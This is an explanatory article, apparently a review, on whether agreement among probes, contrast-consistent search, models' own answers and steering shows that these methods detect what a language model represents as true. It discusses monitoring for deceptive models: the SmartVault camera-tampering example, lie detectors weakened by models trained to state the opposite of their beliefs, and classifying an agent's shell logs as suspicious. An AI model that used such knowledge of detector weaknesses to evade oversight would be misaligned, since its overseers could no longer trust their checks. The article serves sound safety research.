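# Agreement Among Truth-Elicitation Methods as Evidence That They Work

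## Truth-elicitation methods and the missing labels

A truth-elicitation method is any procedure that gives a verdict or a score on whether a language model represents a statement as true. The simplest is to ask the model. Other methods use the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, rather than the text it writes. Interest in these grew from about 2022, because a language model can produce false text for reasons other than a lack of information. It may repeat a misconception common in its training text, agree with a mistaken user, or give the kind of answer that human raters tended to reward.

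The need is greatest where people cannot check the answer themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example, the SmartVault. An AI system runs a building that guards a diamond, and the owners watch the diamond through a camera. Some of the AI's possible plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture still looks fine. A model that correctly predicts the picture in such a case must have taken the tampering into account, and the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They can train a model to answer well about clumsy break-ins, where they can see what happened. They have no reliable training answers for sophisticated break-ins, because their own answers would often be wrong.

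Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a more ordinary example. An AI answers questions about the weather from station reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check answers about those three against the record, but nobody measured sunshine. The AI may still infer the sunshine quite well from the other readings. The developers cannot reward correct answers about sunshine or correct wrong ones, because their feedback cannot depend on something they do not observe. A ground-truth label is a correct answer that people know independently of the method under test, and the sunshine questions have none.

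The missing labels also make the methods hard to evaluate. Without labels, researchers can't count how often a method is right, so a bad method can look just like a good one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) raise this worry in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They warn that if people used such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways no human would notice, its failures could go undetected until one of them was catastrophic. People can still run several methods on the same questions and check whether the answers match, which doesn't require labels.

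### Activations, probes and latent knowledge

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each of the model's layers then computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute the probability of each possible next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it typically holds thousands of numbers. In models that write from left to right, a token's activation can depend only on the text up to that point. Researchers therefore mostly use the activation at the last token of a statement, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, because that activation can depend on the whole statement.

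An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The activations for a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones form two clouds of points. If the clouds lie apart along some line, that line is a candidate "truth direction", and we can use a new statement's position along it to guess whether the model represents the statement as true.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks. Neuroscientists were already fitting linear classifiers to brain scans to work out what a person's brain represents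 at a given moment. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers who probe language models have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they have perfect access to every activation.

Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe with thousands of weights would find a pattern in anything. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on its activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomized model, while all four scored 1.0 on the original. This shows that the pattern comes from the model's training and not from the probe.

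Latent knowledge is information that a model encodes and can use, whether or not it states it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tests models on whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a balanced set, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe on its activations was right on 89.8% of the same questions, which used argument structures the probe had not been fitted to. This shows that the activations contain the information, but it takes a different kind of experiment to show that the model can use it.

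### Supervised probes

A supervised probe is one that researchers fit to labels. They collect statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", run the model on each and store the activations together with the labels. Then they look for a direction that separates the two groups. Logistic regression is the usual tool. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$p(h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h + b)$$

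where $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until the outputs match the labels as well as they can. For a new statement the activation goes in, and a probability that the statement is true comes out.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer something simpler. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and take the difference:

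$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Marks and Tegmark use the difference of means, which requires no optimisation, for a geometrical reason. If the statements also vary in another property, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its own direction to keep that property from interfering. The tilt helps it sort statements, but its direction no longer points along truth, whereas the difference of means does not tilt. When the new statements come from the same source as the old ones, Marks and Tegmark restore the correction by multiplying by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so the score becomes $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$.

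These probes can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a classifier, built by Bürger and colleagues, that distinguished unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. But accuracy depends on the layer, and a probe's accuracy on the kind of statements it was trained on is a poor guide to which layer to use. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted to simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of the same facts, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. This problem went away only in the middle layers.

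A supervised probe for questions that nobody can answer has to be trained on other examples, whose labels are known. Canavan and colleagues, for instance, trained one on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and then applied it to worked solutions of school mathematics problems, hoping that the same direction would work for both. They could measure how well the probe transferred because they had labels for the mathematics, but a user with unanswered questions would have no labels to check against.

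### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that uses no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They reasoned that few properties inside a model other than truth would follow this rule, so searching for one that does might find truth.

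The search begins with contrast pairs. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes each version separately, and the method stores the two activations, $h_i^+$ for the "Yes" version of question $i$ and $h_i^-$ for the "No" version.

The halves differ in two respects. One of them is true and the other false, but also, and far more conspicuously, one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To get rid of this second difference, CCS averages all the "Yes" activations across the dataset and subtracts the average from each of them, and does the same for the "No" activations:

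$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

This step, called normalisation, gives both groups the same centre. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, though they found this matters less.) A linear probe of the same form as before then maps each normalised activation to a probability, $p_i^+$ that the "Yes" half is true and $p_i^-$ that the "No" half is true.

In place of labels, two penalties guide the fitting. The consistency loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one:

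$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\,\right]^2$$

By itself this has a useless solution, namely to give every half of every pair a probability of 0.5. So there is also a confidence loss, which is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \left[\min(p_i^+,\, p_i^-)\right]^2$$

CCS adds the two losses, averages the sum over all pairs and adjusts the probe to reduce that average. Suppose that for the cats question the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 to both, the total would be 0.25, all of it from the confidence loss. If it gave 0 to both, the confidence loss would be 0 but the consistency loss would be 1.

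To get a prediction, the method averages the two available estimates of how probable "Yes" is:

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p_i^+ + (1 - p_i^-)\,\right]$$

For the cats question this comes to 0.85, and anything above 0.5 counts as one answer and anything below as the other.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) and ten datasets. The datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles, the endings of stories, whether one sentence implies another, and question answering, so "truth" here often meant only the correct label for a film review. They left T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Over the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Zero-shot answering, which takes the answer the model rates most likely without showing it any examples, averaged 62.8%,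 or 67.2% after a correction for models that lean toward one answer. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt than zero-shot accuracy did. Logistic regression with labels, which served as a ceiling, averaged 83.7%.

CCS beats corrected zero-shot answering by four points on average, but the margin varies by model. T5 alone accounts for more than half of it, with 71.5% against 58.8%, while on RoBERTa CCS did two points worse than the model's own answers. A more suggestive result came from a prompt that opened with absurdly wrong answers to other questions. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This may reflect latent knowledge that survived while the outputs got worse, but Burns and colleagues caution that opening with correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the prompt's strangeness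 rather than the wrong answers.

Later work makes CCS look more erratic. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran it on Llama-2-7b with 30 random starting points for each of nine datasets. With activations from the answer token, it reached 99% or 100% accuracy on simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. On a dataset of entailment questions it averaged 54%, barely above chance, and on another dataset it averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across starting points. They also found that the confidence loss, besides blocking the all-0.5 solution, draws the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not those directions relate to truth. When they dropped this loss and blocked the all-0.5 solution by other means, accuracy on the cities dataset never exceeded 77%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues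 (2023) had already proved, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that an arbitrary yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

### Which end means "true"

Even when a CCS probe sorts questions perfectly by truth, the procedure doesn't determine which of the two groups is "Yes". Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1-p$. This doesn't change the consistency loss, and it doesn't change the confidence loss for any pair whose probabilities add up to one.

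Published evaluations have mostly used labels to decide which way round to read a probe's output. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways round on each test set and kept the higher figure. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call the step truth-disambiguation, while Canavan and colleagues choose whichever way round gives the better AUROC. This use of labels is no secret, and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) states outright that the probes train without labels but are evaluated with them. The accuracy of a CCS probe scored this way cannot fall below 50%, and a probe that got every question backwards would score 100%.

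Burns and colleagues sketch a way to tell which pile holds the true statements without using labels. If the piles sort statements by truth, joining a statement from each pile with "and" produces a falsehood, because one of the two is false. The pile in which the joined statement lands is then the false one. This works in principle if the model can evaluate such compound statements, but their reported accuracies do not rely on it.

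Someone comparing methods on unlabelled questions might naturally choose the end of the CCS direction that agrees better with another method. That choice guarantees an agreement rate of at least 50% on two-way questions, whatever the probe has found.

### The model's own answers

The third kind of method gives the model the question as ordinary text and runs the model as usual. The crudest version takes the word the model writes as the output. A finer version, which Canavan and colleagues use for their prompting methods, computes a score from the difference between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The sign of the score gives the verdict, and its size gives some idea of confidence. The score can hold information that the written word does not, because a model that outputs "Yes" for every question may still assign "Yes" a higher probability when that is the correct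 answer.

In their 2022 experiments, Burns and colleagues corrected for this by moving the threshold on the score until half of the model's answers were "Yes" and half "No", which added about five points of accuracy. The adjustment uses no individual labels, but it relies on their having balanced the datasets. With a set of unchecked questions, nobody knows what proportion should be answered "Yes".

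Another method is to ask a model whether the answer it just gave is correct. Models can often estimate this, and their estimates improve with scale, according to work by Kadavath and colleagues cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). But if training has taught a model to write what evaluators like to hear, it may do the same when asked about its own answer.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction and observing how its output changes. Given a question or statement, a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, the experimenter replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha v$ and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. One can measure the resulting shift in the model's answer, for example, as the change in the difference between the log-probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues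 published in 2023, used the difference of class means as the direction, and many others have done so since.

Marks and Tegmark ran experiments along these lines on Llama-2 models. They started with a method related to steering, in which the experimenter copies activations from another run of the model. One prompt ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". They ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", then copied activations from that run into the Chicago run, one layer and token at a time. Copying activations at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim, moved the answer toward "TRUE". Once they knew where to intervene, they used the directions from their probes to make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

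A probe can succeed by picking up something that the model never uses, and steering can check for this. Ghosh (2026) gives an example in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. When models from four families were told to play a European scholar of the year 1500, they began calling 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, and the readings of truth probes shifted with the answers. Removing the truth directions from the activations shrank the effect by no more than 13%, so those directions contributed little to the answers.

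Steering differs somewhat from the other three kinds of method. It tests whether a direction influences the model's verdicts more than it gives a verdict on a statement. The direction must be found first, and if it comes from a supervised probe, steering depends on that probe's labels. Schouten and Bloem also explain that the best direction for classifying statements is not necessarily the best one for steering.

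### Four methods on one question

Some studies already use several of these methods together. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) tests whether models recognise mathematics problems that have no solution. It fits one probe to whether each problem is solvable and another to what the model finally says about this, then steers the model along the resulting directions. All of these steps require problems already known to be solvable or unsolvable.

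The next example is a question without a label. An AI agent has run a long sequence of shell commands on a company's server, nobody has had time to review them, and a language model is given the log and asked whether the commands are suspicious. Canavan and colleagues use a question of this kind, but they have labels for it. The figures below are invented to show what full agreement on a single item would look like.

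| Method | What it does here | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe, fitted to simple number comparisons | Reads the activation after "The commands above are suspicious." | Probability of 0.93 that this is true | Suspicious |
| CCS, with its sign fixed on older, labelled logs | Reads the activations after "Are the commands above suspicious?" with "Yes" and with "No" | 0.88 and 0.16, which average to 0.86 for "Yes" | Suspicious |
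| The model's own answer | Puts the question directly | Writes "Yes", with a log-probability 2.1 above that of "No" | Suspicious |
| Steering | Pushes the activations toward "false", then toward "true" | The answer flips to "No" under the first push and stays at "Yes" under the second | Fits "suspicious" |

Suppose the four methods agree like this on 950 of the next 1,000 logs. That would feel reassuring, especially because none of the methods has earned much trust by itself. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and every detector based on activations or token probabilities got much worse. The paper concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

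The four methods might agree because the model represents which logs are suspicious and they all detect that. But they might instead all detect some other feature that neatly divides the 950 logs, such as whether the word "password" appears in them. The table would look the same in either case. Does this kind of agreement justify trusting any of the four?

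## Why agreement might count as evidence, and the independence it needs

Philosophers of science call the reasoning behind that reassurance the argument from coincidence. Applied to the four methods, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The methods differ from one another.
2. They agree.
3. They would be very unlikely to agree unless they tracked the truth.
4. So they probably track the truth.

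The classic case comes from physics. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin collected measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, he counted thirteen independent methods that agreed on the value. The methods relied on phenomena including the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, radioactive decay and electrochemistry (Stegenga 2009, *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*). The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought it would take a miracle for such different measurements to agree if matter were not made of atoms and molecules.

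The first two premises are fairly easy to check. The argument depends mostly on the third, which people usually derive from the first on the grounds that methods that work differently should rarely make the same mistake. Most of the dispute is about whether this step is sound.

Hudson (2026) develops another of Salmon's examples, about witnesses, in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*. Ten people near a crime scene report the same six-character licence plate on a cab. More than two billion such plates are possible, so even poor witnesses wouldn't all name the same one by luck. A truth-elicitation method usually chooses between only two answers, so two methods that guessed at random would match half the time. But over 1,000 logs, random guessing would produce about 500 matches and practically never 950, so 950 matches would rule out luck.

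But witnesses can agree on a wrong plate number for reasons other than luck. Hudson imagines that the cab has a trick plate, which lets the driver display false characters to evade the police. The witnesses still agree, because they all saw the same false plate. Their agreement is good evidence that they saw the same thing, but it doesn't show whether the plate was genuine.

### Trusting a verdict and trusting a method

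People use agreement among methods to gain confidence that a verdict is correct (for example, that a particular log contains suspicious commands) or that a method works (for example, that a CCS probe detects truth at all).

Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, argue that what scientists already know determines whether agreement mainly supports the result or the methods. (Triangulation means studying one thing by several methods.) The more scientists know about their methods and how reliable they are, the more agreement supports the result. If they are surer of the result than of the methods, agreement mostly supports the methods. Brain researchers came to trust fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain, in roughly the second way. They didn't fully understand the physics of the signal, but they could stimulate a macaque's brain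 electrically and check that the images responded.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni see no legitimate grounds for taking agreement as evidence for a result when scientists strongly doubt both the methods and the result. Unlabelled questions come close to this situation. Kuorikoski and Marchionni also reject inferring from 950 matching verdicts that the methods are reliable, and then using that reliability to become even more confident in the same 950 verdicts, because this counts the same evidence twice.

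### What a second matching verdict adds

Suppose for now that we know how accurate the methods are and only want to know how much evidence a verdict provides. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the verdict if the statement is true divided by the probability of getting it if the statement is false. If a method is right 80% of the time on both true and false statements, its verdict "true" has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a statement that started at even odds goes to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability of being true.

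A second method's verdict multiplies the odds again, provided the two methods are conditionally independent. This means that once the true answer is fixed, one method's verdict tells us nothing more about the other's. Before the answer is fixed, good methods ought to be correlated. A newspaper and a radio station will usually report the same score for a baseball game, because both had reporters watching it, and this doesn't stop them from being independent sources. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, write the rule as

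$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg H)}$$

where $H$ is the hypothesis that the statement is true, $\neg H$ is its negation, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two verdicts. The verdicts must be independent given $H$ and also given $\neg H$. Stegenga and Menon prove that if both conditions hold and each verdict supports $H$ by itself, the two together always support it more than either does alone.

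Two conditionally independent methods with 80% accuracy each have a likelihood ratio of 4, so their agreement has a joint ratio of 4 × 4 = 16, which takes even odds to 94%. If the second method had only 60% accuracy, its ratio would be 1.5, and its agreement would raise the odds from the first method's 4 to 1 to 6 to 1. A method with 50% accuracy has a ratio of 1, so even a hundred such methods in agreement would add nothing. If accuracy is below 50%, agreement on "true" is evidence that the statement is false.

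Real methods may share errors. Keep both at 80% accuracy, with errors equally common on true and false statements, and let $c$ be the covariance of their errors, which measures how much more often both are wrong than independence would predict. Independent methods would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the questions, so these two are both wrong on $0.04 + c$. For each to stay at 80%, they must also both be right on $0.64 + c$. The agreement rate is the sum of the two:

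$$(0.64 + c) + (0.04 + c) = 0.68 + 2c$$

The likelihood ratio of an agreed verdict is

$$\frac{0.64 + c}{0.04 + c}$$

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 questions, with even prior odds on each.

| Covariance $c$ | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Agreement rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an agreed verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 40 | 320 | 68% | 16 | 94% |
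| 0.08 | 720 | 120 | 160 | 84% | 6 | 86% |
| 0.16 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 80% |

At fixed accuracy, the more often two methods agree, the weaker the evidence each agreed verdict provides. When they agree on everything, the ratio is 4, the same as for one method alone, because the second always repeats the first's verdict. If they never erred on the same question, they would agree on only 60% of questions, and every agreed verdict would be right.

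High agreement is good news if it comes from high accuracy, but shared errors also raise the agreement rate, and the rate for a single pair of methods can't separate the two causes. If two methods with 80% accuracy agreed on 950 of 1,000 logs, $c$ would be 0.135 and an agreed verdict would have a ratio of about 4.4, so the second method would add almost nothing.

### Different machinery is not enough

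The usual way to tell whether two methods are conditionally independent is to look at how they work. Ian Hacking, writing about microscopes, trusted a structure more when he could see it with instruments based on unrelated physics. Stegenga and Menon call this kind of difference, in the materials, theories and assumptions behind the methods, ontic independence. They argue that it doesn't guarantee the probabilistic independence that the multiplication rule needs.

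They make the point with a murder case. Half of a detective's suspects are from La Jolla, California. The killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects 60% are blond, against 40% of the others, and the figures for type A blood are the same. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability of a La Jolla killer from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both blond hair and type A blood, against 40% of the others. Together the clues lower the probability to 33%, even though the laboratory tests for hair and blood share no substantive assumptions.

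Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, and nothing so dramatic can happen in the symmetrical case above, where the ratio never falls below 4. Their more worrying point is that experimenters often cannot know whether conditional independence holds. This objection is hard to get around for truth-elicitation methods, because checking whether two methods make their errors independently requires knowing which verdicts are errors, and nobody knows that on unlabelled questions. Researchers can measure the overlap in errors on labelled questions and assume that it carries over, but labelled questions tend to be ones that people can answer, and the methods may behave well only on those.

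### When both methods might track something else

The discussion so far has taken the methods' accuracy as given, but in practice accuracy is the main thing in doubt. Evaluating the methods requires a quite different calculation from evaluating a single verdict. The one below compares three hypotheses about two methods: both track truth, both track the same rival feature (a property other than truth that could explain their verdicts), or the methods are unrelated. The probabilities are invented, but not unreasonable for methods with a mixed record.

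| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of high agreement if it holds | Product | Probability after high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both track truth | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.496 |
| Both track one rival feature | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.496 |
| Unrelated | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Each figure in the last column is that row's product divided by the sum of all three products. High agreement lowers the probability that the methods are unrelated from 40% to under 1%, but raises the probability that they track truth only to about 50%. High agreement is equally likely whether the methods track truth or the rival feature, so those two explanations remain equally probable. Even if unrelated methods could never agree this much, the probability that the methods track truth would be exactly 50%.

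Running the methods on another thousand questions wouldn't help if the rival feature predicts agreement there too, because its effect, unlike random error, doesn't average out. The prior probability of a shared rival feature matters far more. If that prior had been 0.05, and the prior for unrelated methods 0.65, the same agreement would have raised belief in truth-tracking to 0.84.

Doubt about the methods should also make us less confident in each verdict. Suppose agreed verdicts are right 95% of the time if both methods track truth, and half the time otherwise. After seeing the high agreement, we should then think an agreed verdict has about a 72% chance of being right. We got 94% in the earlier table only because we assumed the methods were accurate.

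Kuorikoski and Marchionni discuss an account of agreement that the philosopher Jonah Schupbach built around this problem. On his view, a new method is valuable to the extent that it rules out an explanation the earlier ones did not. Scientists who saw pollen grains jiggling in water could try the pollen of other plants, which would rule out a peculiarity of one species but not a vital force in all pollen or some effect of the water. In the numerical example, a third method could be one that would agree with the first two with probability 0.8 if they track truth but only 0.2 if they track the rival. Its agreement would raise belief in truth-tracking from 0.50 to about 0.80.

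### The mesosome

Biologists spent more than two decades studying a structure that appeared under several techniques but doesn't exist in living bacteria. Electron microscopy requires extremely thin slices of a specimen, held in a vacuum, so microscopists first "fixed" their bacteria by preserving them with chemicals, usually osmium tetroxide. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James described folded membranes inside *Bacillus* cells prepared in this general way and named them mesosomes.

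In Stegenga and Menon's account, the evidence looked varied. Fitz-James used several fixation techniques, observed mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes, and claimed to see them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists then purified mesosomes from several species and tested them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a narrower body of evidence, in which only electron microscopes showed mesosomes and nobody ever isolated them. In both accounts, the structures appeared under a variety of conditions.

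Biologists also proposed a function for the mesosome. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls a model in which mesosomes attached a bacterium's DNA to its membrane and then divided in two, so that the copied DNA could separate. Nanninga, an electron microscopist in Amsterdam, began to examine the same kind of bacteria around 1967 by freeze-fracturing, which means freezing living cells, cracking them open in a vacuum and making a metal replica of the broken surface. The technique needs no chemical fixation, and Nanninga saw no mesosomes in unfixed cells. They appeared when he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them.

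His conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. But other experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes, and by the mid-1980s microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes were artefacts of the preparation.

The argument from coincidence failed here at its third premise. The techniques differed and their results agreed, but they would probably have agreed even if mesosomes weren't real, because the specimens had been chemically fixed. Stegenga and Menon call such a shared step an inferential bottleneck. Sharing a step is harmless if the step is beyond serious doubt, as when two microscopes both depend on the wave theory of light, but fixation was open to serious doubt. Examining fixed cells with another microscope would only have added one more agreement. Nanninga's comparison was so informative because he changed the fixation step and kept the freeze-fracturing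 the same.

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that, in this episode, agreement among techniques had failed as a test of what is real. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replied that the more robust body of data eventually went against the mesosome, and that microscopists were right to rely on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this reply needs a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of data is more robust, and nobody has supplied one. Even if Culp is right about the final balance, the agreement among techniques in the early 1960s supported the mesosome, which doesn't exist.

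### Independent for what purpose

Kuorikoski and Marchionni are more optimistic than Stegenga and Menon. They think the methods' characteristic errors need to be independent, and that scientists can often investigate those errors without listing every assumption behind each method. Independence also comes in degrees, and agreement between partially independent methods still gives some support, as in the middle row of the first table, where the ratio is 6 rather than 4.

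They add that two methods can be independent for one purpose and dependent for another. MEG, another brain-scanning technique, tracks the electrical currents of nerve cells. If MEG and fMRI both show activity in the same part of the brain, their agreement is good evidence that this part is active. It is much weaker evidence about what mental task that part performs, because researchers using either technique rely on the same hypotheses about which parts of the brain perform which functions.

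The same distinction applies to probes. If a supervised probe and CCS agree, the activations plausibly contain some feature that divides the statements. But that feature may not be truth, in which case both methods fail together, no matter how differently they found their directions.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni's main example is also the closest to comparing a probe with a model's own answers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject unfair offers, which may be because they care about fairness or because the laboratory situation is odd. Some economists scan players' brains during such games and treat activity in areas linked to emotion as further evidence of a concern for fairness. But if something else in the setup provokes the emotion, it will produce both the rejection and the brain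 activity. Kuorikoski and Marchionni suggest changing the game or altering the emotion directly, for instance with a drug.

A probe and a written answer usually come from the same model reading the same text. If the prompt gives the model a character to play, both may reflect the character's opinions, as happened with Ghosh's scholar of the year 1500. In the mesosome case, different microscopes examined samples prepared with the same fixative. Here, the two methods share the prompt, the wording of the statements and the model's own processing, so an error from any of these could affect both.

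People can also make methods dependent after designing them. Stegenga notes that scientists often calibrate new techniques against old ones, which makes their agreement unsurprising. Choosing the direction of a CCS probe to match a supervised probe and picking the layer where two methods agree best are both calibration of this kind. Stegenga adds that different kinds of evidence usually conflict to some extent, and that scientists have no systematic way to combine them when they do. Someone who tries twenty layers and five prompts will probably find a combination with high agreement. The combinations that disagreed are also evidence, and leaving them out makes the agreement look more surprising than it was.

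### Hudson's case against convergence

Hudson rejects convergence arguments altogether, partly because he thinks conditional independence is too easy to get. If a procedure slightly better than chance is run twice in a row, he argues, the second result doesn't depend on the first once we assume the claim is true. The two runs are therefore conditionally independent, and the second adds support. Repeating the procedure enough times would then push confidence as high as it can go. Hudson thinks this is absurd, since scientists don't get strong support so easily.

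The conclusion is absurd, but the mistake is in the step about independence. Assuming that a claim is true doesn't make two runs independent. If the procedure has a systematic fault, an error on the first run makes an error on the second more likely, whether or not the claim is true. Kuorikoski and Marchionni gave much the same answer to an earlier version of the objection. Repeating one method is sensible when the repetitions are independent and unbiased, as with random samples from a population, but with most methods they aren't.

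So this objection doesn't refute the multiplication rule, but it does apply to careless uses of it. Schouten and Bloem's thirty CCS probes are far from independent, because they were fitted to the same activations from different starting points. Probes at neighbouring layers are also far from independent.

A second objection is more troubling for truth-elicitation. Hudson invents a kind of animal that includes all horses and all dogs. Genetic tests, visual inspection and expert advice would agree closely about which animals belong to it, although no such natural kind exists. Diverse methods can converge on a category that isn't real, or isn't the one we wanted. For instance, a language model might represent "what a well-informed person would write here". This matches the truth on most questions, and a probe, CCS and the model's answers could all agree on it even where it differs from the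 truth.

Defenders of convergence usually reply that the methods must be better than chance at finding the truth. Hudson answers that the evidence then comes entirely from the methods' reliability, so their diversity is unnecessary. This goes too far, because two reliable methods with independent errors are better than one, as the ratio of 16 against 4 shows. But the defenders' reply helps little on unlabelled questions, where people hoped to learn from the agreement whether the methods are better than chance at finding the truth.

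Hudson instead recommends what he calls coherence arguments, in which investigators use different procedures to establish different claims, rather than the same claim, and then check whether the claims fit together. For example, something that tastes sweet, is whitish inside and has a crunchy texture is probably an apple. For a suspicious log, investigators could ask separately whether the commands copied private files, where the files were sent and whether anyone had given permission. Contradictions among a method's verdicts on these questions would be a good reason to distrust it. Consistent verdicts would be less conclusive, because a fictional character's beliefs can also be consistent.

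## What agreement rates reveal without labels

The last section started from the methods' accuracies and calculated how often they would agree. When questions are unlabelled, people have only the verdicts, so they have to work backwards from the verdicts to the accuracies. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) credits Dawid and Skene with being the first to tackle this problem, in 1979, when they graded doctors without knowing the right answers about the doctors' cases.

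If any two methods agree on 950 of 1,000 logs, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the other 50, so they can't both be perfect. On each of the 950, they are either both right or both wrong, and the verdicts alone don't show which. Their average accuracy can therefore range from 2.5%, if every agreed verdict is wrong, to 97.5%, if every agreed verdict is right.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this asymmetry to build an alarm in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any answer key would let every method reach it, given how many verdicts of each kind the methods gave. In one example, a group of human graders and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. Their verdict totals were so different that no answer key could put both above 46% accuracy on all three kinds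 of pair. The alarm has no false positives, but it can never detect that the methods are wrong when they agree.

### Counting the unknowns

Learning more from the verdicts requires assumptions. Two yes-or-no methods can produce four combinations of verdicts on a statement, and the frequencies of the four add up to one, so they provide only three independent measurements. Even if we assume that the methods are conditionally independent, there are five unknowns: the base rate (the share of statements that are true) and each method's error rates on true and on false statements. Infinitely many solutions therefore fit the three measurements.

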